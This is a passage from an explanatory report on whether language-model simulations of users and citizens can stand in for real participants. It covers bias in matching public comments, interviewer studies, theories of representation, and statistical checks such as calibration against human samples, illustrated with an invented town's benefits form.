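lift = a group's share of the matched points ÷ its share of all comments

A group's lift depends partly on which proposals it comments on, so a lift above 1 may not mean, as intended, that a model favored the group. A model writes about the same number of points for every proposal, whether the public sent three or thousands, so a real point is much more likely to be matched when there are few others. Unions tend to comment on proposals that attract little attention, many of them about aviation.

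Suppose one proposal attracts 40 comments, half of them from unions, and another attracts 160, none from unions. Unions wrote 20 of the 200 comments, or 10%. If each comment makes one point and a model matches ten comments on each proposal at random, about five of the 20 matches, or 25%, will be with union comments. The lift is 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5, even though the matches were random.

Spangher and colleagues found the same effect in their data. When they shuffled the group labels within each proposal, which removes any real preference, the lift for unions was still 2.75. They now compare each group's share of the matches with the share it would get if each proposal's matches were drawn at random from that proposal's commenters. Across all the runs, the ratio of the two shares is between 0.97 and 1.04 for every group, so no group gets a large advantage, though random errors in matching would hide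 a bias of a few percent.

All five models agreed with unions less often than with commenters overall (38% versus 57% for GPT-4o mini). Real comments on other proposals from the same agency also agreed with union points less often, 14% of the time compared with 23% to 36% for other groups. The researchers' own comparisons therefore don't support their claim that models side against labor even more than people do. The models seem to side with the typical commenter, who doesn't share the unions' demands.

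This is still a problem for consultation, because agencies consult unions partly to hear about dangers that few others mention, and a model that reproduces typical comments will tend to leave those dangers out. Unions wrote only about 5,500 of the 8.3 million comments that the researchers could sort by type of commenter. Three quarters of the unions' points were about safety, compared with 14% of other groups' points and 6% of the models'.

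### What experienced interviewers notice

Spangher and colleagues could measure what was missing because they had the real comments. A design team that consults a model usually has nothing to compare the model's answers with, so it has to notice the faults by reading. In *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), Kapania, Agnew and colleagues studied 19 researchers with interviewing experience, who should be good at noticing such faults. Between March and June 2024, they asked each researcher to repeat an interview from one of their own recent studies, with GPT-4 Turbo as the participant. Each had the transcript of a real interview to hand.

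Many of the researchers were impressed at first. One had studied older people in care homes and found that the model mentioned the same lack of control over daily routines as his participants had. They began to have doubts after asking several questions. Answers averaged more than 350 words but included few specific places, people or events, and one researcher compared them to "spark notes for an interview". These researchers needed time and a transcript to see the faults, so a designer who has never met a claimant will probably miss some of them.

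Several of the faults concerned whose view the model gave. A researcher who studies how workers see management software noticed that the simulated worker listed benefits that companies advertise to managers but workers seldom experience. Another researcher simulated a low-income Latina student admitted to an elite university, and then an admitted student with no stated background. The model described the first student mainly by what her community lacked. It described the second as having started preparing early, with plenty of money and family support, the picture of merit that the researcher's real participants had challenged.

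The model also rarely disagreed with the interviewer. One researcher had assumed that ride-hailing apps give drivers too little information, until some drivers told her that they got all they needed. Such disagreement is especially valuable early in design, when the team can still easily change its assumptions. If the town asked a simulated claimant how to make the phone call easier, it might get a list of improvements and never learn that the call itself was the obstacle.

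Trust also changes what people disclose. Occupational therapists first told one interviewer that they avoid separating residents with dementia from the others, but on the fourth day they admitted that they often separate them. The model described only the recommended practice. A town that simulated its caseworkers could end up designing for the official procedure instead of the one the caseworkers follow.

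The interviewers had reasons to be critical. They make their living from the skill a simulation would replace, they knew they were reading a model's answers, and all of them lived in the United States. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model now. In the models' favor, one researcher noted that her own recruiting through social media also missed people with little online presence. Some thought a model could help them test interview questions before a study, but another warned that its answers might steer the project in the wrong direction.

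Kapania and colleagues use the term "surrogate effect" for what happens when a model takes a participant's place. They borrow it from Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora, who argue in *Surrogate Humanity* that machines presented as substitutes for human labor conceal the people whose labor they depend on. A simulated claimant depends on text that real people wrote, often without expecting researchers to use it, and on workers who label data and rate answers, often for low pay. The model recombines these people's words, a company sells the result, and the team no longer needs to meet any claimants. Claimants' experiences may then contribute to the design without the claimants having a chance to correct it.

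This effect can occur even when the model is accurate, so better accuracy would not remove it. But it is partly a prediction about how teams behave, and 19 interviews with researchers can't show how often simulation replaces real participants. A team might use a model to prepare for interviews it still conducts, or use one when it would never have interviewed anyone.

### From simulated users to a finished product

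None of these studies measures how well a finished product based on a simulated user's advice works for the group. The audit counts personas, the preference study compares choices, and DOCKET compares comments. Later work could correct some of the errors. For example, the town would discover the missing option if it tested its finished form with claimants who can't speak on the phone, but it would already have signed the contract.

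Nielsen Norman Group's *Can AI Generate Good Designs from Raw User Data?*, published in November 2026, examines the later step of generating designs, using data from real users rather than simulated ones. AI-generated designs were better when the AI received synthesized findings and recommendations than when it received only users' raw comments. Someone therefore has to decide which comments become findings, and it is easy to drop a comment that only one person made.

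Researchers could measure the effect on a group by having some teams consult real disabled claimants and others consult simulated ones, then asking a new group of disabled claimants to apply for benefits with each team's form. They could count how many finish without help and how many give up. Until someone runs such an experiment, researchers can only infer the harm to a finished design from errors at the earlier steps. That inference is strongest where one missing fact can exclude someone entirely, as with the phone call, and weaker where the team is only choosing between two designs that everyone can use.

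## Whether a simulated participant can include anyone

If somebody ran this experiment and the forms designed with simulated claimants worked as well as the others, some critics would still say that the town had not consulted its claimants. They object to who takes part in the decision and on what terms, so accuracy alone wouldn't resolve their objection. Supporters of simulation reply that this standard is too strict, because many teams consult nobody.

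### Resembling a group and acting for it

Political theorists have long argued about what it takes to represent other people, often starting from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Pitkin distinguishes four views, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarizes. A descriptive representative resembles the group, for instance by sharing its members' experiences. A symbolic representative stands for the group in its members' eyes, and a substantive one acts in its interest. On the formal view, representation depends on how the representative got the position (authorization) and whether the group can punish or remove them (accountability).

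Accuracy tests measure only descriptive representation, or resemblance. A synthetic user that gives the same answers as blind claimants resembles them, but they did not choose it and can't dismiss it. Pitkin thought resemblance left no room for accountability. She defined representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them", so a representative needs a way to find out when those people object.

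Fossen, in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, points out that "represent" can mean acting for someone or describing them. A lawyer does the first when she represents her client before the court, and the second when she represents him as an innocent bystander in her closing statement. A synthetic user only describes claimants. Even if the description is accurate, the synthetic user does not act for them.

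People can also become representatives without an election. The philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that an audience makes someone a group's informal representative by treating them as one, for example by relying on their word about what the group wants. The town's designers would do this if they wrote "claimants want" in the requirements based on a model's output. Under Salkin's test, an audience may do this only if four conditions hold: the audience reasonably believes that the representative knows enough, the representative is willing, the group has given its authorization or is ready to, and no other objection remains unanswered. A more accurate model could meet the first condition, but only claimants can authorize it to represent them.

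People might authorize a model to speak for them in some circumstances. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) describes training models to express the preferences of specific absent people in consensus-seeking discussions. If someone agreed to send such a proxy to a meeting, and could read what it had said and withdraw it, the proxy would have an authority that a persona prompt lacks. Its accuracy would affect whether sending it was wise. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) is more cautious and treats digital twins as a way to support collective decisions, not as substitutes for political representation.

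### The argument against replacing participants

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 16 proposals (13 papers or reports and three commercial products) to replace human participants with generative AI. Ten favored the idea, five were mixed and one was critical. Fourteen mentioned speed as a reason, eight mentioned cost, eight mentioned more diverse data and six mentioned protecting participants from harm. One estimated that a model costs about a thirtieth as much as workers hired online, and another suggested simulating "vulnerable populations". The researchers started from proposals that had attracted attention and followed the citations, so the counts describe a prominent debate rather than the whole field.

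Agnew and colleagues first list four practical obstacles. Models make things up, and they struggle to reproduce minority opinions. Opinions also change after a model's training ends, so a model trained before 2018 would not have predicted how social media users' privacy concerns shifted in March of that year. Text also can't replace measures such as reaction time or pupil size. These obstacles weaken the arguments for simulated participants based on speed, cost and diversity. But Agnew and colleagues accept that better models may overcome them, and that they don't undermine the argument that using simulated participants protects people from harm.

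The rest of their case does not depend on models making mistakes:

1. Participation has two aims: to make people's needs and perspectives present in a decision (representation) and to give them power over it (inclusion).
2. A model makes people's views present only in a weak sense. It learned from text that some people wrote, but the proposals give those people no way to correct it when it is wrong or when they change their minds.
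3. Participants have powers, such as withholding data, opting out and protesting. If a model replaces them, these powers pass to the developers or disappear.
4. Research also aims at understanding, which requires researchers to imagine trading places with a participant. They can't credibly do this with a model.
5. Replacing participants therefore conflicts with representation, inclusion and understanding, however good the model becomes.

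Much depends on the definition of participation, which Agnew and colleagues take from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 essay on citizen participation. Someone who thinks user research exists only to find out what people need could agree that a model has no power and see no problem. Research with real people often fails Arnstein's standard too, since someone paid a few dollars to compare two screens has no say in what the team builds, although even a badly treated participant can stop answering or complain. More accurate models would not settle this disagreement, because it is about the purpose of consultation.

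The claim about understanding is more open to evidence. Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien that appears in a laboratory, nudges the mouse and registers a 2 on a seven-point scale of preference between two websites. The researcher can't count this as a preference without knowing whether the alien has any. The example shows why one answer from a model means little by itself, but it is less convincing against a model that has repeatedly predicted people's answers to new questions. People trust a thermometer that has proved reliable, even though they can't trade places with it. More accurate models would therefore weaken the objection to using them for prediction. But designers would still need to know why blind claimants reject a form, and a correct prediction doesn't prove that the model's explanation is correct.

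Agnew and colleagues allow that substitution could be more inclusive if participants helped set the agenda, monitored whether their substitutes conveyed their concerns, and had a way to seek redress. A team that met these conditions would still have to recruit people and keep them involved, so it would save much less time and money than proponents promise.

### What a participant can do that a simulation cannot

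If many claimants decline to take part, perhaps because the town ignored their advice last time, the designers learn that claimants don't trust them. But a model usually declines to answer because of its developer's safety training, so the designers learn nothing about claimants from its refusal.

A claimant can also change the question. If the designers ask which hours suit her for a phone call, she may ask why the town needs to confirm claims at all. A model can write the same question, but the designers can remove it by rewriting the prompt. The claimant can raise it again at the next meeting and bring other people.

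Consent gives a participant some control over her own story. Before she tells an interviewer about a psychiatric admission, she can insist that no caseworker sees the transcript. The people whose writing a model recombines, the hidden contributors in the surrogate effect, had no such opportunity. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) warns that synthetic data can circumvent consent and separate data from the people it represents. It also warns of "diversity-washing", in which synthetic data makes a project look diverse. A crude example would be a town report that counted twelve simulated people as disabled participants.

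People can bargain only if they have something to withhold. An association of disabled claimants might accept a town's plan to share medical records if the town let claimants see who had opened their files, and it could threaten to oppose the plan publicly if the town refused. A model can write both sides of this negotiation, but the town risks nothing by ignoring the result.

After the launch, claimants can ask what happened to their advice, complain to the press or sue. Agnew and colleagues note that a model will not report an unethical project to a regulator. An AI agent with an email account could perhaps send a report, but the people affected would not have decided to send it.

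A more accurate simulation would still have none of these powers. Even if a model predicted with certainty that claimants would refuse, the town could go ahead anyway.

### When the alternative is asking nobody

The case for simulation is strongest where a team would otherwise rely on its own guesses. Consulting a model might improve those guesses, and it takes no power away from people who had none. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) similarly concede in *Fake Plastic Voters* that simulated focus groups may be a net gain in some contexts for a political party with no tradition of holding discussions with voters.

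However, they also expect simulation to change what parties would otherwise do. Simulated results arrive within hours, while human focus groups take weeks, so strategists under pressure will choose the simulation. After several campaigns, they may have lost the skill of interpreting real conversations, such as telling polite agreement from enthusiasm. Even a party that keeps its experienced researchers could lose their judgment if nobody asks for it.

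This loss of skill is a prediction, and Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that people had similar worries about calculators and satellite navigation. To test it, researchers could follow design teams for several years and count how many people the teams interview before and after adopting simulation. More accurate models would not settle the question, and they might speed up the loss of skill by making simulation a more tempting substitute.

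Consultation can also burden the people consulted or put them at risk. Members of a small group may be tired of explaining their difficulties to one project after another, and a claimant who hides an illness from her family takes a risk by attending a workshop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salkin lists five situations in which there is good reason to let an outsider speak for a group: members may be shut out of the discussion, find the task too great a burden, expect the audience to dismiss them, prefer an outsider, or face serious harm if they reveal that they belong to the group. Protecting people from these burdens and risks is the best argument for simulation, since the practical obstacles that Agnew and colleagues describe don't weaken it.

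But Salkin also expects representatives to consult the group, be open about what they do and welcome criticism. An adviser at a disability charity could do this by talking to claimants in private, whereas a model prompted by the town could not. Salkin's exceptions therefore support using a trusted intermediary more than using simulation. Agnew and colleagues add that some communities may be glad to give up the work of participating, but a team should ask them first.

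Groups also particularly need to be represented by their own members during early design. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge argues that this need is greatest where people distrust outsiders or have not yet fully worked out their interests. Claimants have no settled opinion of a form that doesn't exist yet, and they might form one only by discussing it with each other. A model that perfectly predicted their existing opinions could still be wrong about what they would decide after that discussion.

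### Simulated objections as prompts to the imagination

A simulation can be useful without standing in for anyone. John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer have suggested that representatives sometimes represent discourses, or ways of thinking about an issue, rather than people. Designers could likewise use a model to generate the case against phone confirmation without assuming that any particular number of claimants would agree. If that case mentions people who can't speak on the phone, the town can contact speech therapists and ask to meet some of their clients.

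Several recent tools work roughly this way. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes one for novice designers. Its prompt requires exactly four objections from specific groups, allows an aggressive tone and rules out suggestions for improvement. This counteracts models' tendency to agree and ask for small changes. But the model must produce four objections whether the design is good or bad, so its producing an objection is not evidence that anyone holds it.

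*StreetDesignAI* (2026) shows designers of cycling routes the conflicts between personas. It argues that projects can have plenty of opinions and still lack a way to reveal the conflicts between them, but cautions that simulated feedback may be generic and may misrepresent marginalized users.

Designers can also use simulation to test their questions. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) runs a draft study on simulated participants before real people answer it, and treats differences between the simulated answers as evidence about the draft. If one simulated claimant takes "your representative" to mean a lawyer and another takes it to mean a relative, the designers can reword the question before the first interview. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) found that models invented and flattened differences between groups, and it recommends similarly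 limited uses. It warns that teams could misuse unvalidated simulations to bypass real participation.

More accurate models would produce fewer false leads, but a false lead may take only a phone call to rule out. A greater danger is that the designers read a few plausible objections and assume the list is complete.

The philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice as if they didn't know their own class, race or sex. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that a language model might approach impartiality in the opposite way, by representing many people's social positions while having none of its own. This "view from everywhere" could help people see where moral traditions agree and whose perspective a debate has left out.

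Neuman presents this as a research program and sees a separate use for models that answer as members of particular groups. These simulations could help policymakers identify who would experience a proposal differently, anticipate objections and notice wording that hides unequal burdens. In the town, if a model mentions screen readers when it answers as a blind claimant, that shows only that it can use the vocabulary. If it also matches the share of blind claimants who want a paper form, it reproduces average attitudes. Neuman would take a simulation seriously only if it also reproduced how people make trade-offs, disagree within their group and respond when their own interests are at stake.

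To test whether models represent a group's values faithfully, researchers would give the same dilemmas to people and to models assigned matching identities, then compare their reasons and confidence as well as their choices. People whose traits suggest conflicting answers, such as poor conservatives, make a good test because no single stereotype predicts what they will say. The models in earlier studies lost much of the variation within groups, so they would probably fail this test.

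Neuman proposes a different test for impartiality, using invented peoples such as the Orins and the Belans. The town could ask a model to divide a support budget between them, given their numbers, incomes and health, and then repeat the request with the names of real groups but the same circumstances. If the division changed, the model would be responding to the names.

Neuman argues that even a model that passed both tests could not replace consultation, because people have "political standing" as well as opinions. A government that asks a model what a community would say, which Neuman calls "technocratic ventriloquism", has not met its obligation to consult that community. The people affected must be able to correct the model, challenge the weight it gives their views and take part in the institutions that act on its advice. Agnew and colleagues agree on this point, though Neuman is far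 more hopeful about models. The argument applies most clearly to public bodies like the town, since a company designing a shopping app may have no similar duty to consult.

### Conditions for simulated focus groups

Novelli and colleagues propose rules for political parties that depend first on a focus group's purpose. A party may want to see how people form and defend their views in discussion, or to compare options it already has. For comparisons, the rules become stricter as the consequences of mistakes become more serious.

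| Purpose | Cost of a mistake | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|
| See how people form views together | Any | A human group, with AI only assisting |
| Compare options for internal brainstorming | Low | Personas from a prompt or from real data |
| Compare options for a limited, reversible decision | Moderate | Personas from real data, preferably with corrections from people |
| Compare options for a decision with wide effects | High | A simulation corrected by people, then live groups or experiments before the decision |

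By these rules, the town could use simulation to compare two wordings of a reminder letter, but it would need to consult real claimants to learn what they value. It would also need to consult them before signing the contract for phone confirmation, which would be expensive to change.

Using more real data creates privacy risks. A digital twin of a voter may contain political opinions, and one of a disabled claimant would probably contain medical details. Novelli and colleagues also worry about "results shopping", which means running simulations until one gives the desired answer. They recommend that parties document each simulation, have different people commission and interpret it, and give somebody the power to demand a human focus group. People should know beforehand if AI will take part in their discussion.

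The example given with the rules reveals a weakness in them. An imaginary campaign tests three messages on simulated swing voters, who prefer message A, then B, and show little interest in C. In live groups, B gets the strongest response, and people's doubts about A differ from those in the simulation. Nothing suggests that the campaign shows C to any real voters. Since the simulation put A and B in the wrong order, it could have been wrong about C too.

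Novelli and colleagues say that simulation may narrow the options but only people may authorize the final choice. But removing an option is also a decision. If simulated claimants showed little interest in confirming claims by text message, the town might drop the idea before asking anyone who can't speak on the phone. The rule would be safer if simulations could add options but not remove them. More accurate models would make this mistake less often, but the people affected would still have no chance to object.

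Novelli and colleagues also say that parties should never present simulated findings to the public as real opinion. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor at Syracuse University, gives a further reason in an interview with Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*. She worries that leaders will learn from AI what the public thinks and then reflect that artificial picture back to the public. Fossen discusses theorists who hold that representatives' descriptions of a group can shape what its members want. If the town announced that claimants were happy to confirm by phone, a claimant who found the calls difficult might decide she was the exception and say nothing, and later surveys could then appear to confirm the simulation.

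## Checks before relying on a model's account of a group

Rules about when to use a simulation don't tell a team whether its own simulation is accurate. Published studies can't settle that either, because they tested other groups, questions and models. The team has to check for itself, in roughly this order:

1. Write down the decision and the claim about the group that it depends on.
2. Choose the kind of faithfulness that the claim requires.
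3. Decide how large an error would change the decision.
4. Put the same questions to members of the group.
5. Compare the model's answers with theirs, group by group, and with a simple statistical prediction.
6. Repeat the simulation with other wordings and another model.
7. Have members of the group review whatever the model wrote.

The team should finish the first three steps before it sees any simulated answers. Otherwise it may choose a test that the model has already passed.

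### The claim and the error it can tolerate

Suppose the invented town has to decide whether to print a paper version of its benefits form, and printing is worthwhile if at least 20% of blind claimants would use it. The town can test the claim "at least 20% of blind claimants would use a paper form", but "blind claimants need better access" is too vague to test. If a model answering as blind claimants gives 45%, its estimate could be 25 points too high without changing the decision. If it gives 25%, an overestimate of 6 points would change the decision.

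*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), recommends setting acceptable error levels before using a model's output. It sets no universal limit because the tolerable error depends on the task.

The kind of faithfulness to check also depends on the claim. The town should check the group's average for a claim about how many people want something, and the spread for a claim about how much they disagree. If it wants to know whether blind claimants want paper more than sighted claimants do, it has to test the difference between the groups. Some claims need no percentage. For example, the town can show that some claimants can't speak on the phone by finding one real claimant who can't, but not by simulating any number of them.

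A model that is highly accurate about individuals may still be inaccurate about differences. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a demonstration in which a model predicted 90% of human labels correctly, but estimates based on its predictions were so biased that their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

The town could get the same result from a model that is 90% accurate. Suppose 50 of 100 blind claimants and 40 of 100 sighted claimants want a paper form, and the model predicts 90 people in each group correctly. If all ten errors among blind claimants turn a yes into a no, and all ten among sighted claimants turn a no into a yes, its predictions will show 40 blind claimants and 50 sighted claimants wanting the form, which reverses the actual difference.

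### How many people to ask

The human reference sample has a margin of error of its own. For an average or a percentage, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the answers ÷ number of people)

When a group is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With 30 people, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 30) = 0.18, or about 18 percentage points either way. If 15 of 30 blind claimants want a paper form, the share among all blind claimants could plausibly be from 32% to 68%. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

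A model's estimate of 45% looks close to the sample's 50%, but it could still be 23 points too low. To know whether the model is within 10 points, a team would have to survey roughly 100 people, and more to be confident about a borderline result.

Small samples are more useful than this suggests. If the town has only 60 blind claimants in total, asking 30 of them shrinks the margin of error to about 13 points. Thirty people are also enough to reveal most needs that the designers haven't thought of. The chance of missing the blind claimants who also have hearing loss falls from 73% with three reviewers to 4% with 30 people chosen at random.

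This arithmetic assumes that the town chooses people at random. If it recruits through an online panel, the sample will leave out blind claimants who are offline, and the margin of error won't reflect their absence.

### Asking a model who is missing

A team might ask a model which people the team's sample is likely to miss. Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, tried this with an online survey of 946 Florida residents about Hurricane Milton (2024). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict which groups a survey after a hurricane would underrepresent, using published research on disaster surveys but without data on the respondents. They then ranked eight groups by the actual gap between each group's share of the survey and its share of Florida's population, with rank 1 being the most underrepresented.

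| Group | Share of survey | Share of population | Claude's rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 10.8% | 26.0% | 2 | 1 |
| Income over $150,000 | 10.5% | 15.0% | 8 | 2 |
| Asian | 3.5% | 3.0% | 6 | 3 |
| Black | 17.0% | 16.0% | 1 | 4 |
| Renters | 34.1% | 33.0% | 4 | 5 |
| Income under $35,000 | 27.6% | 24.0% | 3 | 6 |
| White, non-Hispanic | 66.7% | 52.0% | 7 | 7 |
| Disabled | 29.1% | 14.0% | 5 | 8 |

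The researchers had decided that a rank correlation above 0.5 would make the predictions useful, but it was 0.12. Claude correctly ranked Hispanic residents among the most underrepresented groups, but it ranked Black residents first even though they were slightly overrepresented in the survey. It ranked the richest group last, although that group was the second most underrepresented.

The test covers only eight groups, so a model with moderate skill could easily score 0.12 by bad luck. The gaps for Asian residents, Black residents and renters are so close that their order means little. The survey also counted anyone who reported a health difficulty as disabled, which may be broader than the census definition. The result gives a team no reason to rely on a model, but it doesn't show that models are bad at this task in general.

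Wang and colleagues still find the ranking somewhat useful, because its mistakes point to groups that need more recruitment. But they found the mistakes by comparing the survey with census figures, which a team can do without a model. The invented town could compare its sample with its own records of claimants' ages, languages and disabilities. Those records leave out people who gave up before applying, so the town would also have to ask charities and clinics who they see. A model could suggest further groups to ask about, as long as somebody then looks for them.

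### Comparing by group and with a baseline

Once the human answers are in, the team should calculate the model's error separately for each group, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall average. In the hurricane study, the researchers deleted some real answers about hurricane preparation and had Claude fill them in, after showing it five other respondents' complete answers. Its average error was zero, but its answers were 0.41 points too low on a five-point scale for people with at least two markers of vulnerability, such as a low income or a disability, and 0.34 points too high for everyone else.

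The same study found an exception to the earlier finding that simple baselines usually beat language models. The researchers' best method gave Claude summaries of 757 real respondents' answers, along with the answers of the five people most like the one it was simulating. Under three of the four patterns of missing answers they tested, a random forest, which is a standard statistical method, had a smaller typical error than Claude. In the fourth, vulnerable people had skipped every question about preparing for the hurricane, and Claude's typical error was slightly smaller (1.44 points against 1.50). Claude also underestimated the missing answers by 0.12 points on average, compared with 0.63 for the random forest.

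The researchers did not test whether the small difference in typical error could be due to chance. Still, a team should run the comparison instead of assuming the baseline will win, and should keep in mind that Claude needed hundreds of real answers to do this well.

The comparison should also count unusable answers. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Llama 3.1 8B often failed to return valid percentages. Its accuracy on the American questions was 51% when the researchers excluded these failures and 22% when they counted them as wrong.

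A team that keeps adjusting its prompt until the model matches the reference sample learns little from the match. It should adjust the prompt using some of the people in the sample and measure the error on the rest. With a sample of 30, that could leave 15 people for the final test and a margin of error of 25 percentage points.

### Changing the prompt and the model

An answer that depends on trivial features of the prompt can't support a decision. *When Synthetic Users Fail* measured how often models changed their answers when the researchers reversed the answer options or rewrote the same profile as a sentence instead of a list. On the American questions, reversing the options changed 9.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 10.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Rewriting the profile changed about 9% of answers. Running the identical prompt twice changed only 1.1% of Sonnet's answers and 2.6% of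 Haiku's. On the international questions, reversing the options changed 14.3% of Sonnet's answers and 22.6% of Haiku's.

Rothschild and colleagues add that small changes in how a prompt conveys a person's identity, such as using a name instead of a label, can matter most for small groups. They also advise rerunning a fixed set of questions from time to time, because a company may change its model without notice.

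The town could run its paper-form question with the options reversed, with the profile reworded and on a second model. If the estimates ranged from 15% to 50%, they would fall on both sides of the 20% threshold, and the town could reject the simulation without further checks. This check needs no participants, so a team may as well run it before recruiting anybody. But it can only rule a simulation out. Models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

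### Heuristic validation and statistical calibration

A team can use its reference sample in two ways, which *This human study did not involve human subjects* calls heuristic validation and statistical calibration. In heuristic validation, the team compares simulated answers with human ones and, if it judges them similar enough, uses the model's answers to related questions without correction. In statistical calibration, the team measures the model's error on people who have answered and corrects the estimate for that error.

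The paper accepts heuristic validation for exploring ideas but not for confirming a claim, because similarity on one set of questions does not guarantee similarity on the next. It describes a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which simulated participants reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model. But they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where real people had shown none. Researchers who tested a model only on known effects would have missed this. The replication rate also fell from 77% to 42% for studies on sensitive topics such as race and gender.

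Simulated answers are safe to use without correction only if the model did not train on the questions and its errors do not distort the quantity the team wants to estimate. For the town, the second condition means that the errors must be unrelated to whether a claimant is blind. To be sure of this, the team would already have to know so much about blind claimants that it would hardly need the simulation.

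Calibration doesn't require an accurate model. Its best-known form is prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest version is:

estimate = average of many simulated answers + average of (human answer − model answer) for the people who were asked

Suppose the town asks 100 blind claimants, and 45% want a paper form. When a model answers as those same 100 people, 60% want one, which is 15 points higher. The town then has the model answer as thousands of simulated blind claimants whose ages and other details match those in its records, and 58% want a paper form. Subtracting the 15-point difference gives an estimate of 43%.

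The model's 15-point overestimate affects both simulated figures, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, leaving a 2-point difference. That difference suggests that the 100 people happened to favour paper slightly more than blind claimants in general do, so the estimate moves down from 45% to 43%.

If the team simulates enough people, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from how much the gaps between human and model answers vary:

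margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the gaps ÷ number of people asked)

| With 100 people asked | Variance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers alone | 0.25 | 9.8 points |
| Gaps, more accurate model | 0.16 | 7.8 points |
| Gaps, less accurate model | 0.30 | 10.7 points |

For yes-or-no answers, the variance of the gaps between people's answers and the model's equals the share of people the model gets wrong, if it errs equally often in each direction. A variance of 0.16 then means that the model predicts 84% of individuals correctly. When people are evenly split, adding the model's answers helps only if it gets more than three in four people right. A model that gives everybody the same answer doesn't help, because the gaps then vary exactly as much as the human answers do.

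A less accurate model can still help if the team gives it less weight:

estimate = human average − weight × (model's average for the people asked − model's average for everyone simulated)

A weight of 1 gives the 43% above, and a weight of 0 leaves the model out. The team chooses the weight that makes the margin smallest. In the table's last row, if the model's own answers are also evenly split, the best weight is 0.4. The margin is then 9.0 points instead of 10.7, and the town's estimate is 45 − 0.4 × (60 − 58) = 44.2%. With a well-chosen weight and a large enough sample, the estimate should be at least as precise as one from the human answers alone.

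Real gains have been smaller than the table's second row suggests. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a study that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. At best, the combination was as precise as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Another study used questions from two large surveys with 100 human responses and gained up to 14%. A 14% gain would reduce the town's margin of error from 9.8 points to about 9.2.

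The method also depends on whom the team asks. If all 100 claimants came from an online panel, the correction would move the model toward the views of blind people who are online. A correction calculated from all claimants together could leave the estimate for blind claimants wrong, so each group needs its own correction. With only 30 respondents, that correction is uncertain.

### Why old questions may not vouch for new ones

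Testing a model on questions that people have already answered saves the cost of a new reference sample. *Necessary for What?* proposes an audit of this kind for survey organizations. They would give the model real and reassigned profiles, then count the group differences it reproduced, missed and reversed, separately for each characteristic and type of question.

The researchers warn that this audit could become a formality. Passing it doesn't show that the model will do well on new questions, where they suspect it may rely even more on the labels in a profile. A person's earlier answers are strong evidence of her views on related topics in the same survey, but perhaps very weak evidence of her views on a form that nobody has used.

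A model may also do better on old survey questions because its training text included the results. If it was trained on articles about a survey, it could match the published percentages without being able to predict answers it hasn't seen. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a review of 53 comparisons between models and human participants, only one of which tested a model on new scenarios and compared its predictions with human forecasts.

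The paper describes a way around this for teams that know in advance which questions they want to ask. The town could write all 40 of its questions about the new form, then ask real claimants 10 of them, chosen at random. As long as the town did not use those 10 to adjust the prompt, the model's average error on them would be a fair estimate of its average error on all 40, even if it had memorized some of the answers. But an average error of 6 points could still include one question where the model was 30 points off, and the town wouldn't know which, so any question that could exclude somebody should go to claimants directly.

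### Interviews and personas with no answer key

Designers read simulated interviews more often than percentages, and there are no correct answers to compare the interviews with. Rothschild and colleagues suggest looking for irrelevant replies, contradictory details, and phrases so specific that the model may have copied them from its training text. These checks catch broken simulations but would miss a fluently written stereotype.

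Asking a model to explain its answers isn't a reliable check. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reviews research finding that models' explanations can leave out parts of the prompt that changed the answer. If a simulated claimant rejects a phone call for privacy reasons but accepts it when the designers reverse the order of the options, privacy probably didn't determine the answer.

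A team can interview a few members of the group before reading any simulated interviews, then use their answers as a partial check on the model's. Suppose six blind claimants mention 20 different needs between them, and the model's answers to the same questions include 30 needs, 8 of which match. The model's answers then cover 40% of the needs the claimants mentioned and miss 12. The other 22 are unconfirmed but not necessarily wrong, because blind claimants who were not interviewed could have them.

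People should do the matching, ideally without knowing which list came from the model. Rothschild and colleagues advise against leaving such judgments to another language model, since models tend to prefer text that models wrote. The team also can't use the six interviews to write the prompt, or the model may repeat them.

The designers can then run the interview again without mentioning blindness. Any point that stays the same is about forms in general. It may be worth acting on, but it isn't evidence about blind claimants.

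Members of the group then review what remains of the account. Earlier studies suggest asking them what is wrong or missing instead of whether the persona sounds right. Turning the persona's statements into open questions also helps. If a simulated claimant says her daughter reads her letters to her, designers can ask real claimants who reads theirs. Some may say nobody does, which they might not have mentioned if asked only to approve the persona.

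The team can mark each sentence in the finished persona as coming from an interview, statistics or the model. A sentence that comes only from the model shouldn't become a requirement until somebody has confirmed it.

### What professional bodies ask for

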